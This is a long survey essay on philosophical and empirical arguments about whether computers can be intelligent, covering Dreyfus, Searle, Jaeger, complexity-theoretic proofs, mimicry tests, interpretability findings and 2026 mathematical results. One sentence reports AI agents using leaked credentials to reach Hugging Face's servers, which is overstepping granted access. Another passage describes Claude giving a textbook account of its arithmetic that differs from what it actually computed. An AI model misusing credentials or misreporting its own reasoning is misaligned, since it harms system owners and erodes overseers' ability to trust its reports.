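Dreyfus described intelligence as knowing one's way around in the world, so he would have expected a program in a sealed room to lack it. As Simon (2024) summarizes his view in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, computers may know *that* something is so but will never know *how* to do things. Someone who has read a book about bicycles knows that a rider must steer into a fall but may still fall off, while an experienced cyclist stays up and may be unable to say how.

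Searle thought that giving the program a body would not help it understand. He imagined that the room was inside a robot. Some of the symbols that reach him come from a camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on following rules. So Searle and Dreyfus can't both be right about what programs lack. Dreyfus aimed his criticism at programs that engineers wrote as explicit facts and rules. A neural network that has learned to keep a robot upright contains no list of rules for balancing. Like a cyclist, it balances without consulting written rules.

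Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, makes a biologist's version of the case and denies that a robot body would be enough. Jaeger relies on three differences between organisms and algorithms:

- **Organisms make themselves.** A cell builds the enzymes, membranes and other parts that keep it going, and those parts build more of the same. This gives it a goal of its own, which is to stay alive. An algorithm's goals always come from a person.
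- **Organisms have no separate software.** A cell's genes specify the enzymes that read its genes. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on many machines.
- **Organisms live in a large world.** They have to work out which of countless facts matter to them, from scarce and misleading information. An algorithm lives in a small world, where people have already defined every problem.

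Jaeger says that treating organisms as though they worked like algorithms is a category error, but also predicts what algorithms will be able to do. They may beat people at well-defined tasks, including chess, scheduling and long mathematical proofs. But Jaeger says they can't compete at setting their own goals, using common sense in a real situation, handling ill-defined problems or changing their frame of reference. These are claims about capability, so a machine that did these things as well as people do could refute them.

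These differences might show that intelligence needs a living body, or only that human intelligence happens to have one. Jaeger counts a bacterium as a true agent because it swims towards food to stay alive, and adds that this takes no cognition. So being alive isn't enough for intelligence. To show that life is necessary for it, Jaeger has to connect self-maintenance with each ability on the list. The connection is strongest for goals, because an algorithm doesn't need to eat and nothing is at stake for it. But being able to pursue a goal is different from having a goal of one's own, since a lawyer can argue brilliantly for a client whose cause means nothing to her.

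The claim about small worlds is harder to defend for agents that use tools. An agent that searches the web or runs a command can receive text that nobody chose in advance, and has to pick out what matters in it. The agents that used leaked credentials to reach Hugging Face's servers found a route that nobody had set out for them as a problem. Jaeger could answer that people still supplied the original objective and the interface. That may be a good reason not to call these systems agents in the biological sense, but they were still able to reach the servers.

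Jaeger also thinks it matters that people build a robot's sensors, whereas an animal grows its own. Yet someone with a cochlear implant, which sends electrical signals to the hearing nerve, can follow a conversation through a factory-made device. The sensor's origin seems to matter less than what its owner can do with the signal. Stephen Hawking did physics for decades while he could hardly move, which shows that a mind can do a great deal of thinking with very little movement. But he had learned about the world with a working body, and he was always a living organism, so his case doesn't show that a machine could do without either.

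Jaeger doesn't claim that the gap is permanent. Researchers have produced self-reproducing patterns in simple computer simulations, but Jaeger doubts that any simulation could capture everything an organism does, and expects AGI, if it ever comes, to come from a biological laboratory. Without the predictions about ill-defined problems and common sense, the argument gives only a reason to reserve the word "agent" for living things.

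### Coping with what nobody can predict

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe argue on different grounds that brains can't be computers. They start from systems that no one can model accurately. For many of them, no one can solve the governing equations exactly, and small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow into large ones. If an error doubles every day, an error of one part in a million takes about twenty days to become as large as the quantity being measured, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days.

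Simon reconstructs what he calls their coping argument in four steps:

1. Computers can't model certain complex systems accurately enough for the purpose at hand.
2. People cope with such systems.
3. If our brains are computers, we can cope only by modelling some of the systems around us that accurately.
4. So our brains are not computers.

Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that people cope by coupling with the systems around them, each continually affecting the other. Philosophers often illustrate this with James Watt's governor, a pair of spinning weights that keeps a steam engine's speed steady without calculating anything. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again.

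Simon grants the first premise for the sake of argument and replies that "cope" has two meanings. If coping means doing as well as we would with accurate models, then we don't cope. We plan picnics that get rained on, and storms and market crashes surprise us. If it means getting by, then a computer could also get by with rough models, because a calculation doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. A sailor with a forecast that is right four days out of five does better than one with no forecast. Premise 2 is therefore false on the first meaning and premise 3 is false on the second, so neither meaning makes both premises true.

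Landgrebe and Smith also argue that the brain is one of these systems, so no computer could emulate it closely enough to think as it does. Simon again finds two meanings in the claim. Nobody may ever be able to predict exactly what a particular brain will do, but building something of the same general kind doesn't require that. Simon calls this reply the Argument from Synthetic Music, because a synthesiser can play a tune well without reproducing every vibration of a particular violin.

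Even if brains aren't computers, computers might still be able to do what brains do. For their argument to limit what machines can do, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that machines can't couple with their surroundings well enough to cope, but even a thermostat is coupled with the room it heats. Their first premise, which implies that no computer could forecast the weather a year ahead, would limit people just as much as machines. A machine can greatly outperform people without being able to predict everything.

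Simon distinguishes this from an older argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. For any consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic, there is a true sentence that it can't prove. Lucas and Penrose held that people can always see that such a sentence is true, so no such system can match the human mind. Simon notes reasons to doubt that we always can. To know that the sentence is true, we would have to know that the system is consistent, and for a complicated system we may have no way of telling.

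### A proof about learning from people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking may be a form of computation, which Searle denied. But they argue that we couldn't build a human-like mind by training a program on human behaviour, because the learning would take an astronomical amount of time or data. They conclude that a human-like machine is so unlikely within the next few decades that any system that seems human-like would be a "decoy".

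They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method she likes, including ones nobody has invented yet. The data consist of pairs, each with a situation *s* and something a person might do in it. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed size, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set that people might show in situation *s*, and *n* measures how complex the situations are. The fraction is the score random guessing would get. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so the program has to beat 1% by a small margin, ε(*n*). The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too fast. She also needs to succeed only with some modest probability.

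To show that this easy-looking task is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program can predict every label, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means that nearly all computer scientists expect no fast method to exist. The proof then goes as follows:

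1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked.
2. Give it the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh strings, and repeat the whole process enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which nobody can do. So she has no such method.

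The problem is in the second step. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the strings and labels can come from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly, while Dr. Ingenia's data come from people. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. The proof shows that no fast method can learn *every* pattern of this general kind, and computer scientists had known something similar for decades. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that can't be learned.

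Guerzhoy also applies the proof to other tasks. Replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of pictures, leaves the mathematics unchanged, so the proof seems to show that no program could feasibly learn to label them. But neural networks have done so since 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Those networks succeeded partly because of their inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Their design suits natural images. Another design may suit human behaviour, or perhaps none suits it well enough, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to know which. A child's brain presumably has a helpful bias, since children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model gets.

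Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by finding a human behaviour that is as hard to learn as their strings. For instance, people can follow scrambling procedures from cryptography, whose results look random to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy answers that people would need pencil and paper for this, and that a program that saw their working might learn the procedure easily. If we hide both the working and the key, we make the task impossible by withholding the information needed to learn it.

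The same gap appears in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), which argues for limits on how well computers could discover proofs. Its first premise is that the difficulty of deciding, in general, whether a statement is provable accurately measures the difficulty of finding proofs. The general problem is extremely hard, and for many formal systems no program can solve it. But that result also applies to human mathematicians, who keep proving theorems, as AI systems now do. The theorems people care about aren't a random sample of all provable statements, so finding their proofs needn't be as hard as solving the general problem.

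Van Rooij and Guest also object, independently of the proof, that AI models don't explain human thought. A Radboud University news page illustrates their view with the tides, which people could predict from tables long before they knew what caused them. The researchers may be right, but sailors could still rely on the tables without an explanation.

Unlike Searle's argument, a repaired proof would limit what machines can do. But the limit would apply to behaving like people, while superintelligence requires doing better than people at nearly all mental work. The two overlap where the work involves other people, since a negotiator, for example, has to anticipate what the other side will do. In other work, a machine can do better than people without being able to imitate them. A chess program that beats every grandmaster may be quite bad at guessing which move a grandmaster would choose.

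## Whether today's models only imitate

The arguments so far apply to any computer, including ones nobody has built. Critics also claim that today's language models only imitate intelligent people. If so, the models should do badly wherever they have nothing to copy, which researchers can test.

### What mimicry is

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, warn that calling a system's behaviour mimicry presupposes that nothing beyond imitation is going on, which is a large part of what a critic has to prove. Imitation can lead to a real ability. A child who learns to swim by imitating other swimmers, for example, really does swim.

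Mimicry here means producing the outputs of a capacity without having the capacity. An actor who plays a surgeon says the right words and holds the scalpel correctly, but couldn't take out an appendix. Subasioglu and Subasioglu define a system as mimicking a capacity if it reproduces the outward signs without the internal mechanism that people ordinarily think the capacity requires.

That makes the charge testable, provided that people agree on the mechanism, which they often don't. A pocket calculator really multiplies, though its circuits are unlike anything in a brain. Subasioglu and Subasioglu themselves separate human-like intelligence, which works the way ours does, from human-level intelligence, which performs as well as ours. A forecast of superintelligence needs only the second kind.

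Another test is how a system behaves on problems unlike the ones it copied. If it only mimics a capacity, it should fail on them, as Ryle's trained seal would if asked for a new trick. In a Quanta Magazine podcast interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes success limited to familiar problems as performance without competence.

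Mitchell also tells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s. If someone asked him for 14 plus 12, he tapped his hoof 26 times. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was reading unconscious signals in people's faces. Similarly, an AI system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers could still answer them when researchers withheld the diagrams, because something in the wording revealed the answers.

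Bumblebees have done better on a test of this kind. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* describes an experiment in which bees watched a trained bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When their turn came, they rolled the nearest ball, although the trained bee had rolled one farther away. Bees that only copied would have rolled the farther ball.

Such a test is harder to run on a language model because outsiders seldom know what was in its training text, so they can't be sure which problems are new to it. Mitchell isn't even sure what it means for a model to transfer its skill to a new area of mathematics if its developers have already trained it on nearly everything people have written about mathematics.

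### Turing's game and Block's machine

Turing wanted a test that didn't depend on anyone's definition of thinking. In his imitation game of 1950, an interrogator puts typed questions to an unseen man and woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part.

As Rapaport points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), Turing had already noted that examiners use a one-player version of the imitation game, the oral exam, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan.

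Passing the Turing test proves more when the examiner tries harder. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Gilestro reports that judges in one study took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, and that GPT-4.5 later did better than chance in the original three-player version. These were short chats with ordinary judges, who are easy to impress. Rapaport recalls a user who pretended to be Hamlet while talking to Eliza, a simple program from the 1960s. When Eliza happened to repeat an earlier remark next to a later one, the user saw the play in a new way, but the insight came entirely from the user.

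In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass as intelligent in conversation with even the most aggressive examiner. Its programmers write down every possible conversation of a certain length and store a sensible reply at each point. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the stored reply. It would talk as sensibly as the programmers do, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own. He concluded that whether a machine is intelligent depends on how it produces its replies, not only on how sensible they are.

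No one could build this machine. If an examiner has 50,000 tokens to choose from and types a reply of 500 tokens, the number of possible replies is

50,000⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10²³⁴⁹

and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those replies are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish hardly helps. If only two tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 2⁵⁰⁰ replies, or about 10¹⁵⁰. So no real system that can cope with whatever an examiner types does it by looking up whole conversations.

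This doesn't affect Block's point about principle, since a machine needn't be possible to show that something could talk intelligently without being intelligent. It also doesn't rule out less demanding kinds of mimicry. A program might store many fragments and rules for combining them, as Eliza did on a tiny scale.

Gilestro also argues from size that the language model Llama 3.1 70B can't contain a full copy of its training text, because the model takes up about 140 gigabytes and the text came to at least 30 times as much. But a common file compressor also shrinks text, to about a third of its size, and Gilestro concedes that such a program comprehends nothing. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts that models sometimes reproduce boilerplate and famous texts word for word, but says that most of their output recombines patterns from many sources. We can't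 infer from a model's size how deep those patterns go.

### Experiments in which models fail

The best-known experiment on the critics' side concerns exams. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam can reveal whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

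They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that gives each possible example a 1 if it fits the concept and a 0 if it doesn't, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if, for every interpretation *f* that a person might have,

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*

A person who gets these questions right has understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets all of *S* right but still misinterprets the concept elsewhere. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. If models can go wrong in ways that people never do, passing an exam that works for people may be weak evidence that a model understands the concept.

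To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly judged that its words didn't rhyme.

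The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification rate so that guessing would score 1. The models actually misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, compared with half for guessing. In the LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic objected to the same doubling elsewhere in the paper and halved those figures to undo it.

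A more serious weakness of the experiment is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this only with examples. One concept was the Shakespearean sonnet, and plenty of people who can define one would struggle to write fourteen lines of iambic pentameter. For the psychological biases, the models classified posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts supplied the right answers, but ordinary readers might well have disagreed.

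Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models are consistent, which requires no comparison with people. They had each model produce an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later asked the same model which it was. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about a third of the time, but those of o3-mini, which its developers had trained to reason before answering, were inconsistent less than 2% of the time. In a harder version, the models wrote their own questions, answered them and marked the answers. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. In this version, o3-mini's marking was wrong about a third of the time.

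All these models are old by now. In a related test from August 2026, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable answers. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged correctly 93% to 96% of the time on the simplest task, but GPT-5.1 scored 26 percentage points lower at listing and Opus 8 points lower. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 67% to 98%, which left almost no gap. The gap is real, but much of it seems to come from making the models answer without reasoning.

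A model can also fail a test for a different reason than the failure suggests. In a classic test of whether children can track other people's beliefs, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, recount how the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 had passed the original test, but it still answered as if the person would believe the label. Although this looks like a memorised answer, models made such errors partly because they missed what a transparent bag lets a person see. Other researchers later found that many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled this out.

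### Orbits and towers

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether accurate prediction shows that a model has grasped a cause. They trained a network on the paths of planets until it predicted them very well. Kepler could also predict these paths, using ellipses, without knowing why planets move as they do. Newton explained their motion with a force proportional to both masses that falls with the square of the distance between them.

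To find out which of the two the network resembled, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. If it had already learned Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. They then used another program to search for a formula that matched the predicted forces, and the result was a nonsensical law.

This is good evidence that a system can predict without being able to explain, as sailors do when they use tide tables. But the network was small and trained only on orbits, and a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), suggests that the failure came partly from its set-up. The network's input included a planet's whole past path, so it could succeed by fitting a curve. When the researchers limited the input to the most recent positions and made the predictions smoother and more stable, the network developed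 an internal representation of force. But they had to supply the useful assumption that the next moment depends only on the present one, which Newton had to find for himself.

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used puzzles that they could make steadily harder, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The models coped with moderately hard puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, and giving them the solution procedure hardly helped.

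Alex Lawsen replied within days, naming the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and that some of the models had written that they were stopping for this reason. Apple had also counted models as failing when they didn't solve some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves, models readily produced one for 15 disks.

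That reply explains only some of the failures. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, letting the models give their moves in stages. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when the puzzles were solvable, but they still began to fail at around eight disks. So they did have trouble carrying out a long routine without a mistake. Most people would too if they had to dictate the 255 moves for eight disks without touching them, and no one would conclude that they can't think. Keller and Eisenmann similarly object that Apple's inference treats thinking as something a system either has in full or lacks.

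The ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt to build a test that solvers can't pass from memory. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite the second edition, on which systems that had mastered the first edition scored in the low single digits. But in February 2026 Google reported that its Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on the second edition.

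The test works only while its questions stay secret. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the foundation behind ARC-AGI declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules would have let the company keep the private puzzles. If the puzzles leaked into training text, a model might score well only because it had already seen them.

### Language and thought

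In November 2025 Benjamin Riley argued in The Verge that a model of language can't become a model of thought, because language isn't thought. He cited brain scans showing that people use different regions for language and for mathematics, and stroke patients who have lost most of their language but can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. Riley wrote that a language model, by contrast, would have nothing left without language.

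The neuroscience seems sound, but it describes how human brains divide the work. A network that learns from text could still learn about more than language. Text contains chess games, proofs and repair manuals, and being able to follow a proof helps in predicting its last line.

The name "language model" is also too narrow for the newest systems. Keller and Eisenmann note that many of the most powerful ones take in images, audio or video as well as text. Developers train them on tasks where only the right answer earns a reward. Riley's argument fits a model that has learned only from text much better than it fits these systems.

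If people can think without language, then another critic, the Oxford University Press essayist, was also wrong to claim that intelligence depends on thinking in a language.

### Inside the models

Interpretability researchers look beyond a model's behaviour and try to find out how its network turns inputs into outputs. If models worked mostly by retrieving stored answers, these researchers should find evidence of it.

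Researchers use a probe, which is a simple program, to try to read a particular fact from the numbers inside a network. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. A probe could read from the network's internal numbers which squares were occupied and by which player. The network was also using this information, because when the researchers changed those numbers to describe a different position, it proposed moves that were legal in the new position.

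Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network first memorised its training examples, but later learned to calculate the answers by representing the numbers as waves and combining them with trigonometry. This method also gave the right answer for sums that were not in its training examples.

Researchers at Anthropic have traced some of the steps a full language model takes. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When they replaced that representation with one of California, the answer became Sacramento. A model that had only stored "Dallas" and "Austin" together wouldn't have responded this way. They also found that the model picked candidate rhymes for its verse before it began the line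 that would end with one.

Sinha's remark that language models have "no concept of truth" has also become harder to defend. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which a probe on a small Llama model distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. The statements were simple and unambiguous, so the result doesn't show good judgment, but it suggests that a model may produce a false statement even when its internal activity indicates that the statement is false.

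Some of the findings favour the critics. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. Claude had calculated the answer, but when the researchers asked how, it mimicked a school textbook and described carrying the one. Rapaport compares such explanations to those of split-brain patients, who confidently invent reasons for things they have done. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore poor evidence either way, though people are also unreliable about their own mental processes.

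Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello, with a less favorable result. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, the boards it produced often had the wrong pieces but allowed the right legal moves. The network did more than copy, since it had kept track of what it needed to predict the next move. But it lacked a full picture of the game, because it confused positions that allowed the same moves.

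Nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works. In a 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete explanation had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work likely to produce results within 18 months. Lindsey reported more success in translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, though the translations weren't yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The research so far refutes the claim that models only copy, but it doesn't show how much of what they do goes beyond copying.

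### The mathematics of 2026

An open problem in mathematics makes a good test of mimicry, because nobody has written down an answer to copy.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2*n*. Erdős found arrangements that do slightly better and thought that none does much better, meaning that the largest possible count grows more slowly than *n*¹⁺ᶜ for every positive *c*.

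The mathematician Steven Strogatz, who interviewed Mitchell for Quanta Magazine, said that the proof joins two parts of mathematics in a way that nobody had really tried. Mitchell agreed that this was creative, but it reminded her of a program Douglas Lenat wrote decades ago, which combined mathematical ideas by the hundred. Most of the results were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the new model had gone down, and how it could tell when it was on the right one. Her question is fair, but a system that can tell is doing the selection that Lenat's program left to people.

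A second result is harder to attribute to luck. A polynomial map sends each point to a new one by a formula made of sums and products. One example is (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*), and the map (*x*, *y*) → (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map expands or shrinks space near each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture held that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

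By July 2026 someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which also disproves it in every higher dimension. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was extremely quick to verify, but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. One only has to compute the map's Jacobian determinant and show that the map can't be undone, for instance by finding two points that it sends to the same place. A brute-force search would probably fail because there are far too many polynomial maps to try one by one.

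The model couldn't have copied this counterexample from anywhere, and Tao's remark makes blind search an unlikely explanation. A critic can still say, no doubt correctly, that it imitated the methods of human mathematicians. Every student of mathematics does the same, and anyone who solves a new problem with a borrowed method has the capacity to solve such problems.

Researchers can also check directly for copying. Gilestro describes a project in which a Google system worked on 700 of Erdős's open conjectures and produced apparently new solutions to five of them. The researchers searched its reasoning for "subconscious plagiarism", their term for repeating a solution from the training text without attribution. A critic who wants to attribute a result to memory should likewise look for the original.

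These results cover only some of what mathematicians do. Strogatz distinguishes solving problems from building theories, and thinks AI isn't yet as good at coming up with new concepts. Mitchell wonders whether success in pure mathematics will generalize any more than Deep Blue's success at chess did. She may be right, but even if the ability doesn't extend beyond pure mathematics, that wouldn't make it an imitation.

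In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. They meant human understanding, although the statement can sound, when quoted by itself, like the critics' claim that machines produce answers without understanding them. Mathematicians have valued hard problems because people usually had to learn something to solve them. A machine can now supply the solution before anyone has learned anything from the problem, which would be a loss even if the machine understood everything.

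### Whether performance counts as evidence

In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that today's language models already have general intelligence. They argue that we should judge machines by what they can do, as we judge other people, since we can't look into anyone else's mind. They define general intelligence as enough breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth within each. They don't require perfection, since no person is perfect, and they don't claim that the models are superintelligent.

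Their evidence is a series of performances, each more demanding than the last. They admit that nobody can explain in detail how the models acquired these abilities, but think that performance should decide the question anyway. Subasioglu and Subasioglu draw the opposite conclusion from that admission. They add that a test score reflects both a system's ability and how much of the material it has already seen. Nobody calls an adult unintelligent for failing an exam in a subject they never studied, and for the same reason a high score may show only that a model has studied a great deal. This is a good objection to the bar exam, since models have read a great deal of preparation material for it, but a weaker one to the disproof of a conjecture that had stood for 80 years.

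Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, proposes saying only that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, since saying that it does know the law requires a further inference. Salvaggio also finds the argument from performance circular, because engineers design these systems to produce the same signs we use to recognise intelligence.

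This is partly right. Developers do train models to please human judges, so a pleasing answer is weak evidence of anything else. But they didn't train a model to seem to have refuted the Jacobian conjecture, and whether the counterexample is correct doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it.

Salvaggio concedes that there is little difference between seeming able to program and being able to, because code either works or it doesn't. The same must hold wherever someone can check the result, which includes mathematics, engineering and much of science. But Salvaggio also asks how a machine could write as if it had felt a police baton in its back, or give a lonely person company. These examples concern experience and presence, and they may be good reasons not to rely on a machine for certain kinds of work, but they give no reason to expect it to fail at other work.

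Gilestro thinks many critics have made their position impossible to refute. In what Gilestro calls the mimicry trap, someone assumes in advance that a certain kind of being can't have some ability. When the being behaves in a way that would normally count as evidence of the ability, they call the behaviour imitation. Their view can't be refuted if no possible behaviour could have changed it.

Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who published a book of accomplished poems in 1773. Eighteen prominent men examined her before they would attest that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Wheatley could not have refuted him by writing another poem, because he had found no particular fault in the ones she wrote. Gilestro stresses that the comparison concerns only the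 form of the mistake, and that nothing about language models resembles the wrong done to Wheatley.

A recent study of AI comes close to the same pattern. Researchers asked six models and a group of laypeople to rate the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance. According to Gilestro, the researchers still described the models' success as an "illusion of knowledge", but said only that the people used different and less consistent indicators.

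Gilestro separates reasonable doubt from the trap by asking critics what a machine would have to do before they dropped the charge of mimicry. The answer has to be a test that someone could run, that would also count if a person or an animal passed it, and that the critic names beforehand and sticks to. Demanding that a model rediscover relativity from the physics of 1904 would break the second condition, because hardly any people could do that. A critic could instead ask a model to learn an unfamiliar board game from its rulebook and play as well as people who had spent the same time on it.

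Many critics can meet this challenge, and Gilestro lists several positions that avoid the trap. A critic can doubt, for instance, that a model's words are connected to the world in the right way, and say what would count as evidence of a connection. Mancoridis and colleagues said in advance what would count as a failure and then counted the failures, which is how a critic should proceed.

The challenge doesn't reach critics who never relied on evidence from performance. Searle's man in the Chinese room answers perfectly by design, so Searle couldn't have named a test, and that alone doesn't make him wrong. Gilestro replies that such critics add an ingredient, call it *E*, that makes no difference to anything we could observe. Let *B* be all the evidence from behaviour, *M* all the evidence from inside the machine, and *I* the claim that the machine does everything an intelligent being does.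 Then

P(*B*, *M* | *I*, *E*) = P(*B*, *M* | *I*, not *E*)

so no evidence could make *E* more or less likely than we thought it at the start. Gilestro would cut *E* out by Ockham's razor, the rule against assuming more things than an explanation needs. The equation alone doesn't show that *E* is absent. Many people think that consciousness is a real ingredient of this sort, and Gilestro sets consciousness aside. But if *E* makes no difference to what a machine does, someone who believes in it and someone who doesn't should make the same predictions about which problems the next model will solve.

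## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can be exceeded

Even if today's models have some intelligence, forecasts of superintelligence assume that models will come to have more of it than we do. Some critics leave open what intelligence is but deny that it comes in amounts, as the philosopher Tim Crane does in an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*.

In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Mike Brock (2026) argues against the claim by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. On Altman's view, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. But how many times more intelligent one model seems than another then depends on the unit used to measure resources. If we take the base-10 logarithm of cost in dollars, a model that cost $1,000 gets 3 units and one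 that cost $1 million gets 6, so the second would seem twice as intelligent. If we measure cost in cents, the same models get 5 and 8 units, and the second would seem only 1.6 times as intelligent.

Altman could stop saying that one model is "twice" as intelligent as another and still claim that intelligence increases in equal steps, which he needs when he writes about the value of "linearly increasing intelligence". But if we know only which of two models is more intelligent, we have no reason to prefer the logarithm of cost as the measure, because cost and its square root rank the models in the same order. Brock finds the same assumption in a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a "smart high schooler". The difference between school grades is a distance in intelligence only if children develop along a single dimension.

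Windows on Theory (2023), a computer science blog, makes the more cautious claim that computation is the "local unit" of intelligence, meaning that among models trained by the same methods, those that use more computation are more intelligent. This may well rank the models correctly, but computation measures what goes into a model and doesn't provide a unit for the intelligence that results.

### What makes something a quantity

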